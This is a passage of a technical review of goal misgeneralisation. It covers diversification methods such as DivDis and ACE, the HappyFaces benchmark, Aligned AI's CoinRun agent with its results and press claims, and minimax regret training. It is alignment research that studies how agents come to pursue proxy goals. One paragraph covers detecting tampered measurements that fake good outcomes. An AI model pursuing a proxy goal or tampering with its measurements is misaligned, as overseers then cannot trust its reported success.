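Mistakes by the heads can lower this penalty. If the expression head mislabels ten of the 90 matching images, five of each kind, the heads disagree on 20 images instead of 10 and the penalty falls to about 0.19. The regulariser does not change, because the head still labels half the images "happy". The cross-entropy term penalises such errors on labelled images, but nothing directly penalises them on unlabelled ones.

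Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, give the general condition. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of unlabelled images that count as happy by expression and by word. The correct pair has zero mutual information only at the mix rate

$$r^* = q_1(1 - q_2) + (1 - q_1)q_2.$$

If the two features are independent and balanced, the face and the word disagree in 50 per cent of images. If they are independent but 90 per cent of the faces smile and 90 per cent of the words are HAPPY, they disagree in 18 per cent. DivDis can therefore suit a low mix rate, but only when the features are unbalanced.

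Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already measured this dependence using images that join a digit and a vehicle. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method that trains classifiers one after another and penalises each new one when it agrees with an earlier one on an unlabelled image. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100 per cent, where the two features always conflict. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

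Adding classifiers did not fix this. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two. The choice of network and its earlier training also mattered, and the second-best choice scored up to 20 points lower than the best in standard tests. The researchers could alter the unlabelled data so that one type of network found the intended feature while another did no better than guessing. A different alteration reversed the result. The second concept a diversification method finds therefore depends on inductive bias as well as on the penalty.

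### Different slopes instead of different answers

A slightly older method needs no unlabelled images. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained up to 96 classifiers in parallel and compared their *input gradients*, the rates of change that the CoinRun attribution maps also used. For classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$, the penalty adds up

$$\nabla g_i(h^k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h^k)$$

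over the training images, where $h^k$ is the list of features extracted from image $k$. The product is large when both classifiers respond strongly to the same features. All the classifiers have to give the correct answer on the training images, but with different slopes there, their answers diverge as images become less like those in training.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object such as a car. All four pictures predicted the label in training, but only one did in each of four tests. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on each test.

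| Picture that predicts the label | 32 ordinary networks | 96 networks with the gradient penalty | Network trained with only that picture informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Object | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

The ordinary networks all learned only the digit, even though they started from different random settings. Simplicity bias is so strong here that repeating the training doesn't produce a classifier that uses anything else. With the penalty, the collection contained classifiers for all four pictures, although the one for objects was not much better than chance.

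Teney and colleagues used the test answers to pick out the best classifiers. In practice, someone would have to find the right one among 96 without those answers. Teney and colleagues argue that any method needs extra information to generalise in the intended way, but that this information isn't needed until someone chooses a classifier. Their approach also separates producing candidates from choosing among them, but the list is much longer and nothing indicates which differences will matter.

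Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of the gradient penalty on the altered Waterbirds images, where it scored 33.4 per cent on the worst combination, no better than an ordinary pair of networks. But they allowed it only two classifiers, and it does not use the unlabelled images that DivDis relied on, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of unlabelled images than for one penalty over the other. Training on such images also has a drawback. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, describe encouraging models to disagree on supplied out-of-distribution samples as computationally demanding.

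### Disagreeing only where it counts

Aligned AI released HappyFaces without publishing its "extrapolate" method. A reader of a follow-up post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman asked how the company's technology worked and was told that a forthcoming paper would give the details. In 2025 Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong and Gorman, described a version of ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, for images and text. The company has also applied ACE to CoinRun.

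ACE starts from the observation that two heads trained on the same labels already differ slightly. For each unlabelled image $x$, it computes the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and the probability of the reverse. It then takes the $k$ images with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement and trains the heads as though those disagreements were correct labels:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \bigl[\ell(0 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, \theta_2)\bigr] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \bigl[\ell(1 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, \theta_2)\bigr].$$

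Here $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two selected groups, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the settings of the two heads, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The algorithm selects new groups for each batch of images. Images outside these groups add nothing to this loss, so the heads can give the same answer for a smiling face marked HAPPY.

The designer sets $k$ by assuming a minimum mix rate. With the 100 images above and a minimum of 10 per cent, $k$ is 5 for each kind of disagreement. At a true mix rate of 10 per cent, there are five images of each conflicting kind, so the correct pair of heads can have zero loss. If the designer instead assumes a minimum of 50 per cent, $k$ is 25, and each group has to include 20 matching images on which the heads should agree. The method then forces the same kind of error as DivDis.

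Setting the assumed minimum mix rate too low also causes problems. If the true rate is 50 per cent and the minimum is 10 per cent, the correct pair of heads still has zero loss, but the loss uses only 5 of the 25 images of each conflicting kind, so many other pairs would also satisfy it. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that a loss which the correct pair minimises may have other minima far from that pair.

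Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent on six datasets, with three training runs per setting. ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 10 per cent beat all other methods when the true rate was 10 per cent, but did worse as the rate rose. ACE with an assumed minimum of 50 per cent was the best method at rates of 50 per cent and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100. Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to decide which head to score on which concept, so the results measure how well each method finds the two concepts but not how well it chooses between them.

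Methods often differ on the second concept. On the original Waterbirds images, where a few labelled birds appear on the wrong background, ACE with the higher minimum scored 92.8 per cent on birds and DivDis scored 91.0. On backgrounds, ACE scored 90.7 per cent and DivDis 72.9. The two methods perform similarly as bird classifiers, but performance on both concepts counts in a benchmark like HappyFaces.

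The algorithm isn't given the true mix rate, so Daniels and colleagues tried to infer it. They ran ACE with many assumed minimum mix rates and looked for the highest one that did not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic ones. However, they already knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose the threshold for "noticeably", which they call ad hoc. They also warn that the heads can fit every label while learning to disagree about some unrelated feature, perhaps the lighting in a set of faces.

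Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on detecting measurement tampering. A language model learns to predict whether several measurements will all report a good outcome, and the task is to distinguish real good outcomes from ones where someone has tampered with the measurements. About 10 per cent of the apparent successes were fake. On a task about guarding a diamond in a vault, ACE scored within one percentage point of the best method on a standard measure of detection. On a task with generated stories, it clearly beat the baseline methods but not the best method. DivDis did worse than ACE on both tasks.

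With measurement tampering, no human was needed to choose a head. Tampering never occurs when the outcome is good, so whenever the measurements and the outcome disagree, the measurements indicate success and the outcome is failure. The head that predicts failure whenever the two heads disagree must therefore be the one that tracks the outcome. In HappyFaces, disagreements go both ways, since a smiling face can carry the word SAD and an unsmiling one the word HAPPY.

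### Is HappyFaces a clustering task?

On the Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that the benchmark has little to do with out-of-distribution problems and looks more like clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. The commenter described a simple solution, which is to sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify cluster A, which matches the "happy" examples, and cluster B, which matches the "sad" ones. The other two clusters are C and D. One classifier then counts A and C as happy, and the other counts A and D.

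The commenter did not expect this approach to win, because its first step ignores the labels. Semi-supervised clustering, which uses labels for some of the data to help find groups, should do better. The commenter added that poor results from clustering would suggest that two classifiers are too few to cover every way a concept can split.

The objection is right about the structure of the task. Once an algorithm has found the four groups, only the labels of C and D remain open, which leaves four possible classifiers. The clustering solution keeps two of them. The other two, "happy if the face smiles or the word is HAPPY" and "happy only if both are true", fit every labelled image just as well. The DivDis loss disfavours this second pair. At a 50 per cent mix rate, the pair's mutual information is about 0.08 nats, compared with zero for the first pair. The regulariser also penalises it, because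 one classifier would answer "happy" for 75 per cent of images and the other for only 25 per cent. But this preference assumes that real concepts are independent and balanced. A designer who cared about avoiding false alarms might want "both are true".

One participant in the discussion pointed out that anyone could crop the images and train one classifier on the text and another on the face. Aligned AI replied that this would be cheating, because it relies on the entrant's own knowledge of what the features are. The participant agreed for benchmarks, but said that a customer buying an alignment solution would want it to include as much domain knowledge as possible.

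Aligned AI replied that it agreed about the value of such knowledge and that it intended HappyFaces as a toy model of monitoring. Engineers who know the domain would train a model and watch it in use, and the algorithm would help them detect and correct unexpected model splintering. The commenter accepted this framing. Under it, the ban on cropping is reasonable, since engineers can't crop out a feature that nobody has thought of. But monitoring is harder than the benchmark, because entrants to HappyFaces know that there are exactly two concepts to find and that the unlabelled images contain conflicts between them, while a monitoring algorithm would have to discover both facts from incoming data.

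## The ACE agent: two candidate rewards and one human answer

An image classifier only needs the right concept, but an agent must also learn how to act on it. In September 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported an experiment that covers both stages. Their ACE agent learns CoinRun with the coin at the wall, observes a few levels with the coin elsewhere, and derives two reward functions that both fit its training. A person chooses one, and the agent trains again to maximise it.

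### Fifty levels without rewards

The agent first trains with ordinary reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. It learns to play, but its rewards fit both "go right" and "get the coin" equally well.

The agent then explores 50 new levels for 50 steps each, with the coin in a random place. The game gives no reward in these levels, even if the agent touches the coin. These levels provide the unlabelled data, about 2,500 screens. Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by displacing the coin in 2 per cent of levels, but that came to 2,000 levels, and their agent could earn rewards in all of them.

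ACE uses these screens and the earlier rewards to construct two candidate reward functions. One is high when the character reaches the coin, the other when it reaches the right-hand end. The candidates agree on every training level but disagree on the new ones, much as the two HappyFaces classifiers disagree on a smiling face marked SAD.

After a person picks one of the candidate reward functions, the agent trains for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, with rewards from that function. It needs this training because a reward function only scores situations, and an agent that has always run right has had little practice in turning round.

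The extra training is short compared with the 200 million steps for which Langosco and colleagues trained their agent. If it turns an agent that runs to the right into one that is reasonably good at getting the coin, the agent probably had most of the necessary skill already. Shah and colleagues require this before they call a failure goal misgeneralisation.

### The human answer

A person sees two images, each showing a situation that scores highly under one of the two candidate rewards. They provide one bit of information by choosing which situation deserves the high reward.

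A single bit can do so much because the training rewards have left the odds between "get the coin" ($R$) and "go right" ($R'$) where they started. Suppose the person picks the wrong image with probability $\varepsilon$. After an answer in favour of the coin, the odds become

$$\frac{P(R \mid D, \text{answer})}{P(R' \mid D, \text{answer})} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}.$$

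With even prior odds and one mistake in 20 answers, the coin is now ahead by 19 to 1.

The choice of images matters as well. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how many labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ classifiers when someone labels randomly drawn examples instead. If the best classifier's error rate is lower than the runner-up's by $\Delta$, then

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

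labels identify it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument is that each measured error rate has to land within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, and the chance that any of them misses shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate. For two classifiers and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points.

In CoinRun the difference could be far smaller. Each level contains at most one screen on which the character first reaches the coin and one on which it first reaches the wall, so the candidates might conflict on only 100 of the 2,500 screens, or 4 per cent. The bound is then about 5,500 labels, more than the number of screens. Bounds of this kind are loose, and far fewer labels would usually be enough, but random labelling would waste most of a person's effort on screens where the candidates agree. ACE avoids this by asking about situations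 where they disagree.

The bit measures only the final choice between two rewards. It is enough because the algorithm, or whoever fixed the number of candidates, has already narrowed all the reward functions that fit the training data to those two. Choosing among 96 candidates, the number of classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained in parallel, would take about seven yes-or-no answers, and no number of answers would help if the intended goal were missing from the list. Armstrong's view that producing candidates is the larger problem therefore applies to his own agent.

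The answer also doesn't show whether the chosen function is accurate. A function that responds to the coin could yield the same winning image as one that responds to the ledge under the coin. A person looking at one example of each might not notice the kind of unrelated feature that Daniels and colleagues warn about. More pairs of images, from different kinds of level, would make such a mistake easier to catch.

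How well people can answer will also depend on the domain. Leask and colleagues built a real version of the apocryphal tank detector that learns to tell sunny days from overcast ones because all its photographs of tanks were taken in sunshine. Anyone shown pictures of a tank under cloud and an empty forest in sunshine would see the ambiguity. An equivalent pair is harder to imagine for a goal such as fairness, which no single image can show. Armstrong suggested to the journalist Jeremy Kahn that a language model might one day put the candidate objectives into words.

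In the new environment, the agent gets no reward information from the game, but it does get some from a person, who says that one situation deserves a high reward and another does not. This answer is the most useful piece of information about the reward, so Armstrong and colleagues' description of the agent as using no new reward information there is true only of the game. Armstrong wrote at the time that Aligned AI also had methods that choose the best reward function without human feedback, but he did not describe them.

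### Pursuing both goals

The *prudent* agent does not use the human's answer. It trains to maximise the average of the two candidate rewards, $(R + R')/2$, so it does best by reaching both the coin and the wall. An average has no diminishing returns, unlike the sum of logarithms that Armstrong described to Filan, and this affects what the agent should do when fetching a coin is dangerous.

Suppose each goal is worth 1, and the only danger is the detour to the coin, which the character survives with probability $p$. If it skips the coin and goes to the wall, the average of the two candidate rewards is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If it tries for the coin first, the average is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A prudent agent should fetch the coin only when $p$ is above one half, while an agent that cares only about the coin should try whatever $p$ is. So even a perfectly trained prudent agent would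 collect fewer coins than an agent perfectly trained to get the coin.

The rules of the game may add to this. In the original CoinRun, a level ends when the character touches the coin. If Armstrong and colleagues kept that rule, an agent could satisfy both candidate rewards only by running to the wall first, avoiding any coin on the way, and then coming back for the coin.

The average also depends on the scale of the two reward functions. Multiplying one candidate by ten doesn't change the behavior of an agent that pursues it alone, but it gives that candidate ten times as much weight in the average. Because the candidates are learned, someone has to make their scales comparable before "prudent" means weighting both goals equally.

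### Success on 50,000 levels

Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often each agent got the coin. The baseline always moves right, choosing at random between running and jumping, and does not learn.

| Agent | Success rate | Coins collected in 50,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always-right baseline | 55.50% | 27,750 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 29,565 |
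| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 32,710 |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 35,850 |

The baseline's score is high because a randomly placed coin often lies in the path of anything that moves right, and reaching a coin near the start takes only a few lucky jumps. The raw percentages therefore overstate the agents' skill, and their margins over the baseline are more informative: 3.63 points for the standard agent, 9.92 for the prudent agent and 16.20 for ACE.

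The ACE agent still failed on 14,150 levels, more than one in four. The success rate doesn't show whether it died on those levels, got stuck or ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted failures of skill separately from failures of goal, and doing the same here would show how many of the remaining failures come from the agent's goal. If the agent mostly died on its way to the coin, a better reward function would not help.

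### Turning back for the coin

Recordings of individual levels help explain the results. On one short level, the standard agent and the ACE agent both jump over the coin and land to its right. The ACE agent then jumps back and takes the coin, while the standard agent continues to the wall and jumps up and down against it.

This is good evidence that the ACE agent responds to the coin, because an agent that had only learned to move right would probably not turn round.

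On another level, the coin lies at an edge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight to the coin, while the standard agent stays at the left of the level. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) attributes this to the standard agent's fear of the monster. But staying put serves neither goal, so this level shows a difference in skill or caution as much as a difference in goals. Extra practice of any sort on similar levels might have got the standard agent moving.

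Two chosen levels can't show how common either behaviour is. A simple check would be to count, across all 50,000 levels, how often each agent turns back after passing a coin. Another would be to make the coin invisible, as Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues did with their agents. An agent that seeks the coin should then lose most of its advantage, but one that has only become better at surviving should keep it.

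### Practice as a rival explanation

The ACE agent trained for 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins before the test, while the standard agent had no training in such levels. Part of the 12.57-point gap between them could therefore come from this practice rather than from the reward function ACE found.

The cleanest control would be to run the whole ACE procedure twice and change only the human answer. The person would pick the coin in one run and the wall in the other, and both agents would train for the same number of steps in the same levels. Practice would explain none of the improvement if the agent given the wall answer scored about 59 per cent, and about half if it scored 65 per cent.

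The prudent agent partly substitutes for this control. If it had as much further training as the ACE agent, then only their reward functions differed, and the extra training cannot explain the 6.28-point gap between them. The effect of choosing the right goal would then be at least that large. This comparison does not show what caused the 6.29-point gap between the standard agent and the prudent one.

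To test how good the learned reward function is, the experimenters could train the standard agent for 100,000 steps in the same new levels with the game's real reward switched on. If ACE performed nearly as well as that agent, its reward function would be nearly as good as the real one for this purpose. A large gap would suggest that the function is inaccurate in some levels. Training with the real reward is also the easier alternative to ACE in a game, where the designers can simply provide rewards in 50 more levels. ACE is worth using only when rewards are hard or impossible to obtain in the new situation but unlabelled observations are easy to obtain.

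Shah and colleagues' agent learned to collect coins anywhere without any such algorithm, which shows that the right experience alone can greatly change an agent's goal. The comparison agents therefore need the same experience as ACE.

### Luck as a rival explanation

Each agent's success rate $s$ over the 50,000 test levels has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/50{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap of 12.57 points is far too large to be due to the random choice of levels.

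The same training procedure can produce considerably different agents, depending on the network's random starting point and the order of its experience. Testing one agent on more levels does not reduce this uncertainty, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much results vary across training runs. If, for illustration, a training procedure's success rate had a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The gap between the prudent and the standard agent would then be unremarkable, and the gap between ACE and the standard agent would be suggestive but not conclusive.

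Results from this family of methods can vary that much. When Daniels and colleagues trained classifiers on the original Waterbirds images, ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 10 per cent scored 53.9 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background, give or take 12.8 points. With a minimum of 50 per cent, the spread was 2.3 points. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these spreads is closer to the CoinRun agent's.

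The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, as Shah and colleagues did with ten training runs per setting, and to report the spread. Each repetition should also draw a new set of 50 unlabelled levels, because Benoit and colleagues measured sensitivity to unlabelled data, and with a sample this small an unlucky draw could affect the result.

### An algorithm without a description

Armstrong and colleagues show what the agent did but not how ACE turned 2,500 screens into two reward functions. Kahn reports that a patent was pending. The obvious candidate for the method is the loss function that Daniels and colleagues later published, but they report no experiment with a reinforcement learning agent and do not cite the 2023 CoinRun result.

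The published loss might not work in CoinRun without changes. If the two heads labelled single screens as rewarded or unrewarded, then by the count above the correct heads would conflict on at most 4 per cent of the exploration screens, and on fewer if the character often failed to reach the coin or the wall within 50 steps. Daniels and colleagues' lower setting for the minimum conflict was 10 per cent, which would force the heads to mislabel some screens. Either the company used a much lower minimum, or it selected the screens in some way, or the agent's version of ACE works differently.

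Even for classifiers, ACE can be implemented in different ways that change the results. Daniels and colleagues gradually raised the assumed mix rate during training, which substantially helped the version with a minimum of 50 per cent when conflicts were rare. They treated the two kinds of disagreement separately on balanced data and together on unbalanced data, which had a large effect. The weight on the disagreement loss ranged from 1 to 8 across datasets.

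Someone has to make these choices without knowing the right answers in the new situation. Daniels and colleagues found that the total loss, including the part from unlabelled data, predicted ACE's test performance very well. The loss on labelled data alone was misleading, because a lower loss tended to go with a higher test error. If the designers of the CoinRun agent had instead tuned it by counting the coins it collected in levels with displaced coins, the tuning would have indirectly given the agent information about the intended goal. There is no indication that they did so, but readers need to see the tuning procedure to rule it out.

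Publishing the code, or at least the loss function and the settings, would let others remove one component at a time to see which ones the result depends on. They could also replace ACE with DivDis and compare the two using the same levels, the same human answer and the same further training.

### "Solving" and "surpassing"

The 2023 paper *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* claims less than its title suggests. It says that ACE can solve one standard challenge, CoinRun, and that this points to how people could come to trust autonomous agents in new and critical situations. When Armstrong announced the result, he called it progress on goal generalisation and wrote that solving goal misgeneralisation would be a huge step towards alignment.

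Even the narrower claim is too strong for an agent that misses more than a quarter of the coins. The experiment shows only that one agent given a learned reward function and some practice collected clearly more coins than an agent given neither, and that on at least one level it turned back for a coin it had passed.

Aligned AI went further in its press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*. The company announced that it was the first to "surpass" CoinRun, by teaching an AI to think in human-like concepts. The release gives no success rates. CoinRun has no pass mark, so "surpass" can only mean doing better than earlier agents under the same conditions. In the release, Rebecca Gorman, the company's chief executive, speaks of "a seismic shift for countless industries" and calls the benchmark the linchpin for cars that can drive from San Francisco to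 Phoenix on unfamiliar streets.

The release also omits the human choice. It says AI systems must generalise because they otherwise need human intervention to discern the correct goals, and that ACE worked out that it should go for the coin. But a person told the agent that scored 71.70 per cent which goal was correct. The prudent agent scored 65.42 per cent without this help, but it pursued the wall as well as the coin.

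Kahn was more careful in one respect, since he said the achievement depended on the results holding up in real-world testing. He reports success rates of 59 and 72 per cent, but describes the baseline as an agent "performing random actions". An agent that always heads right is a much stronger baseline in a game where right is usually the way forward. He also calls 59 per cent the best that previous software could do, but it is the score of an ordinary agent that nobody had tried to improve, and Armstrong and colleagues did not test a rival method.

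Kahn's account of the algorithm also leaves out the person. He describes ACE as forming two hypotheses about its objective and testing which one better fits the new data. That test could not distinguish between them, because the new levels contain no rewards to test them against.

Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with 25 levels instead of 50, and that the company wanted an agent to find the right objective the first time it meets unfamiliar data. Kahn connects this goal to the 2018 death of a woman hit by an Uber self-driving car as she crossed a road in Arizona. He says the training data had shown pedestrians only at crosswalks, and that a system would have needed to learn from a first encounter to save her. The ACE agent cannot do this yet, because it needs dozens of harmless encounters, a person to consult and time to retrain before it has to behave correctly.

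### After 2023

The main later publication on ACE is the 2025 work on classifiers by Daniels and colleagues, which Aligned AI partly funded. Its results make it more plausible that some version of ACE could find two reward functions in CoinRun, but they provide no new evidence about the agent's 71.70 per cent figure.

As of October 2026, there is no known independent replication of the CoinRun experiment and no known public release of the agent or a product built on it, although Leask and colleagues had earlier invited readers to sign up to test the company's image method. Aligned AI lists other products in its press release, including a filter against attempts to jailbreak chatbots and an algorithm that keeps language models from producing gender-biased text, but does not say that either uses ACE.

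## Minimax regret: finding the levels that separate two goals

ACE needs a person to choose between its candidate goals. In a game, the designers can instead look for levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour and train the agent there with the correct reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a way to automate this search in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. An *adversary*, a program that chooses the training levels, looks for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. Nobody has to specify the proxy goal. An agent that runs past coins does badly wherever the coin is out of its way, so the search leads to those levels.

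Minimax regret training removes the ambiguity from the data by giving the agent rewards in the situations that its original training data left open, so it is not extrapolation in Armstrong's sense. It only works if levels that separate the two goals exist, the adversary can find them, and the reward in them is correct.

### Regret and distinguishing levels

The *return* of a policy in a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards discounted. Let $V(\pi; e)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $e$, measured by the intended goal $R$. The *regret* of the policy is its shortfall from the best policy for that level:

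$$G(\pi; e) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; e) - V(\pi; e).$$

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese 21 steps away, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step. The best route gives a return of $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$, so a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of 0.98. If walls seal off the cheese, every policy gives a return of zero, so the regret is always zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by how well policies that are optimal for the proxy goal $R'$ do on the intended goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best return on the intended goal by more than $C$. The definitions are deliberately one-sided because they are meant to identify levels where training would penalise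 an agent for pursuing the proxy. Whether a policy that is optimal for the intended goal does badly on the proxy is irrelevant here.

The shift from training to deployment is a change in the mix of levels. The share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. Langosco and colleagues' basic experiments are the extreme case, with $\alpha = 0$.

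### Two theorems

Training never finds a perfect policy, so both theorems assume only that the optimiser returns a policy whose objective value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. It may return any such policy.

The first theorem concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let $V(\pi; \Lambda)$ be the average return over a mix $\Lambda$, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

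$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$\text{and} \quad V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

A policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as well trained and then fail in deployment. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, in a way that loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so the policy's average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the optimiser's tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

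The second theorem replaces average return with *minimax expected regret*. The optimiser now looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary has chosen the worst possible mix of levels for that policy. If

$$\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi'; \Lambda) + \varepsilon,$$

then

$$V(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

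The proof relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. Some ideal policy therefore plays every level perfectly and has zero regret, so the minimum on the right of the first inequality is zero. The trained policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix. Conversely, any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix must meet the minimax condition.

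### One per cent of levels and a two per cent tolerance

Suppose 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing in training and 90 per cent are in deployment. Every level is worth 1, and the optimiser tolerates a shortfall of 2 per cent. We can compare a mouse that always runs to the corner with one that goes for the cheese but fails to reach it 2 per cent of the time.

| | Runs to the corner | Goes for the cheese, fails 2% of the time |
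|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average return in deployment | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Regret in a distinguishing level | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The best possible average in training is 1, and the optimiser accepts any average of at least 0.98. Both mice pass, and the corner-runner scores higher. Under the minimax objective, the adversary can put all its weight on distinguishing levels, which raises the corner-runner's regret to 1, fifty times the tolerance. But the corner-runner's average loss exceeds the tolerance once these levels make up more than 2 per cent of the mix, so tripling their share would be enough to rule it out here.

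The clumsy mouse passes the minimax test only if its failures are spread evenly over the levels. If it always fails in the same 2 per cent of levels, its regret there is 1, and the adversary can choose those levels every time. A tolerance of 2 per cent on the worst case is therefore far stricter than 2 per cent on the average, although $\varepsilon$ denotes the tolerance in both theorems. The second theorem gives a strong guarantee if the stricter tolerance is met, but no method for meeting it.

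The first theorem also has a limit. It proves that a misgeneralising policy can pass, and does not predict that training will find one.

### What the guarantee needs

An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If it always gets within $\eta$ of the worst possible regret, the trained policy is within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the best return in deployment.

Partial observation is a more serious problem. The proof relied on a policy that knows which level it is in, but a CoinRun agent sees only the part of the level around its character. If two levels look alike but require different actions, no policy can play both perfectly, so some regret is unavoidable. In a T-shaped maze, for example, the agent might earn 1 for choosing the arm with the goal and lose 1 for choosing the other. With no sign of where the goal is, its average return is 0 at best and its regret is at least 1.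 The adversary can then keep choosing T-mazes indefinitely. An ordinary maze worth 0.9 never produces a regret above 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to learn it and could keep pursuing the wrong goal there.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identified this stagnation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add the unavoidable regret to their bound as an extra term, and suggest that a similar refinement of the objective would deal with it. Their own games avoid the problem by showing the agent the whole level.

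An adversary that chooses the levels with the lowest return, which is simpler to measure than regret, fails because it picks levels that nobody can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze game, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary kept for most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The agents did not even learn to play ordinary levels well. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has zero regret.

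### Three grid games

The experiments use three mazes based on those of Langosco and colleagues. Each is a 13-by-13 grid where each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. A mouse moves one square at a time, for at most 128 steps. The network receives the maze as a stack of yes-or-no maps, one for walls, one for the mouse and so on.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
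|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The labels in the last two columns are approximate. For example, a level with displaced cheese does not separate the two goals if the cheese is behind walls. In keys and chests, the goals differ by degree, since even an agent that is good at opening chests may collect two keys on one trip. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level.

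In the dish game, the cheese and the dish are symmetrical to the network, so the researchers had to create a bias deliberately. They made the dish easier to learn by recording its position on six maps and the cheese's on only one.

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Every method trained the same type of network with the same learning algorithm, PPO, for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests.

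### Three ways of choosing levels

*Domain randomisation*, the ordinary method, draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout training, so an agent meets levels that distinguish the two goals as often as the mix contains them.

The other two methods belong to *unsupervised environment design*, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as generating training environments that adapt to an agent's capabilities. One program, the teacher, chooses levels, and another, the student, learns to play them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher gives every level the same value. A teacher that instead sets each level's value to the student's regret is the adversary of the second theorem.

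*Robust prioritised level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the training mix and estimates the agent's regret on them without training the agent. In others it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay in the store, so the agent can train many times on a rare level that distinguishes the two goals. But the method cannot use kinds of levels that are missing from the training mix.

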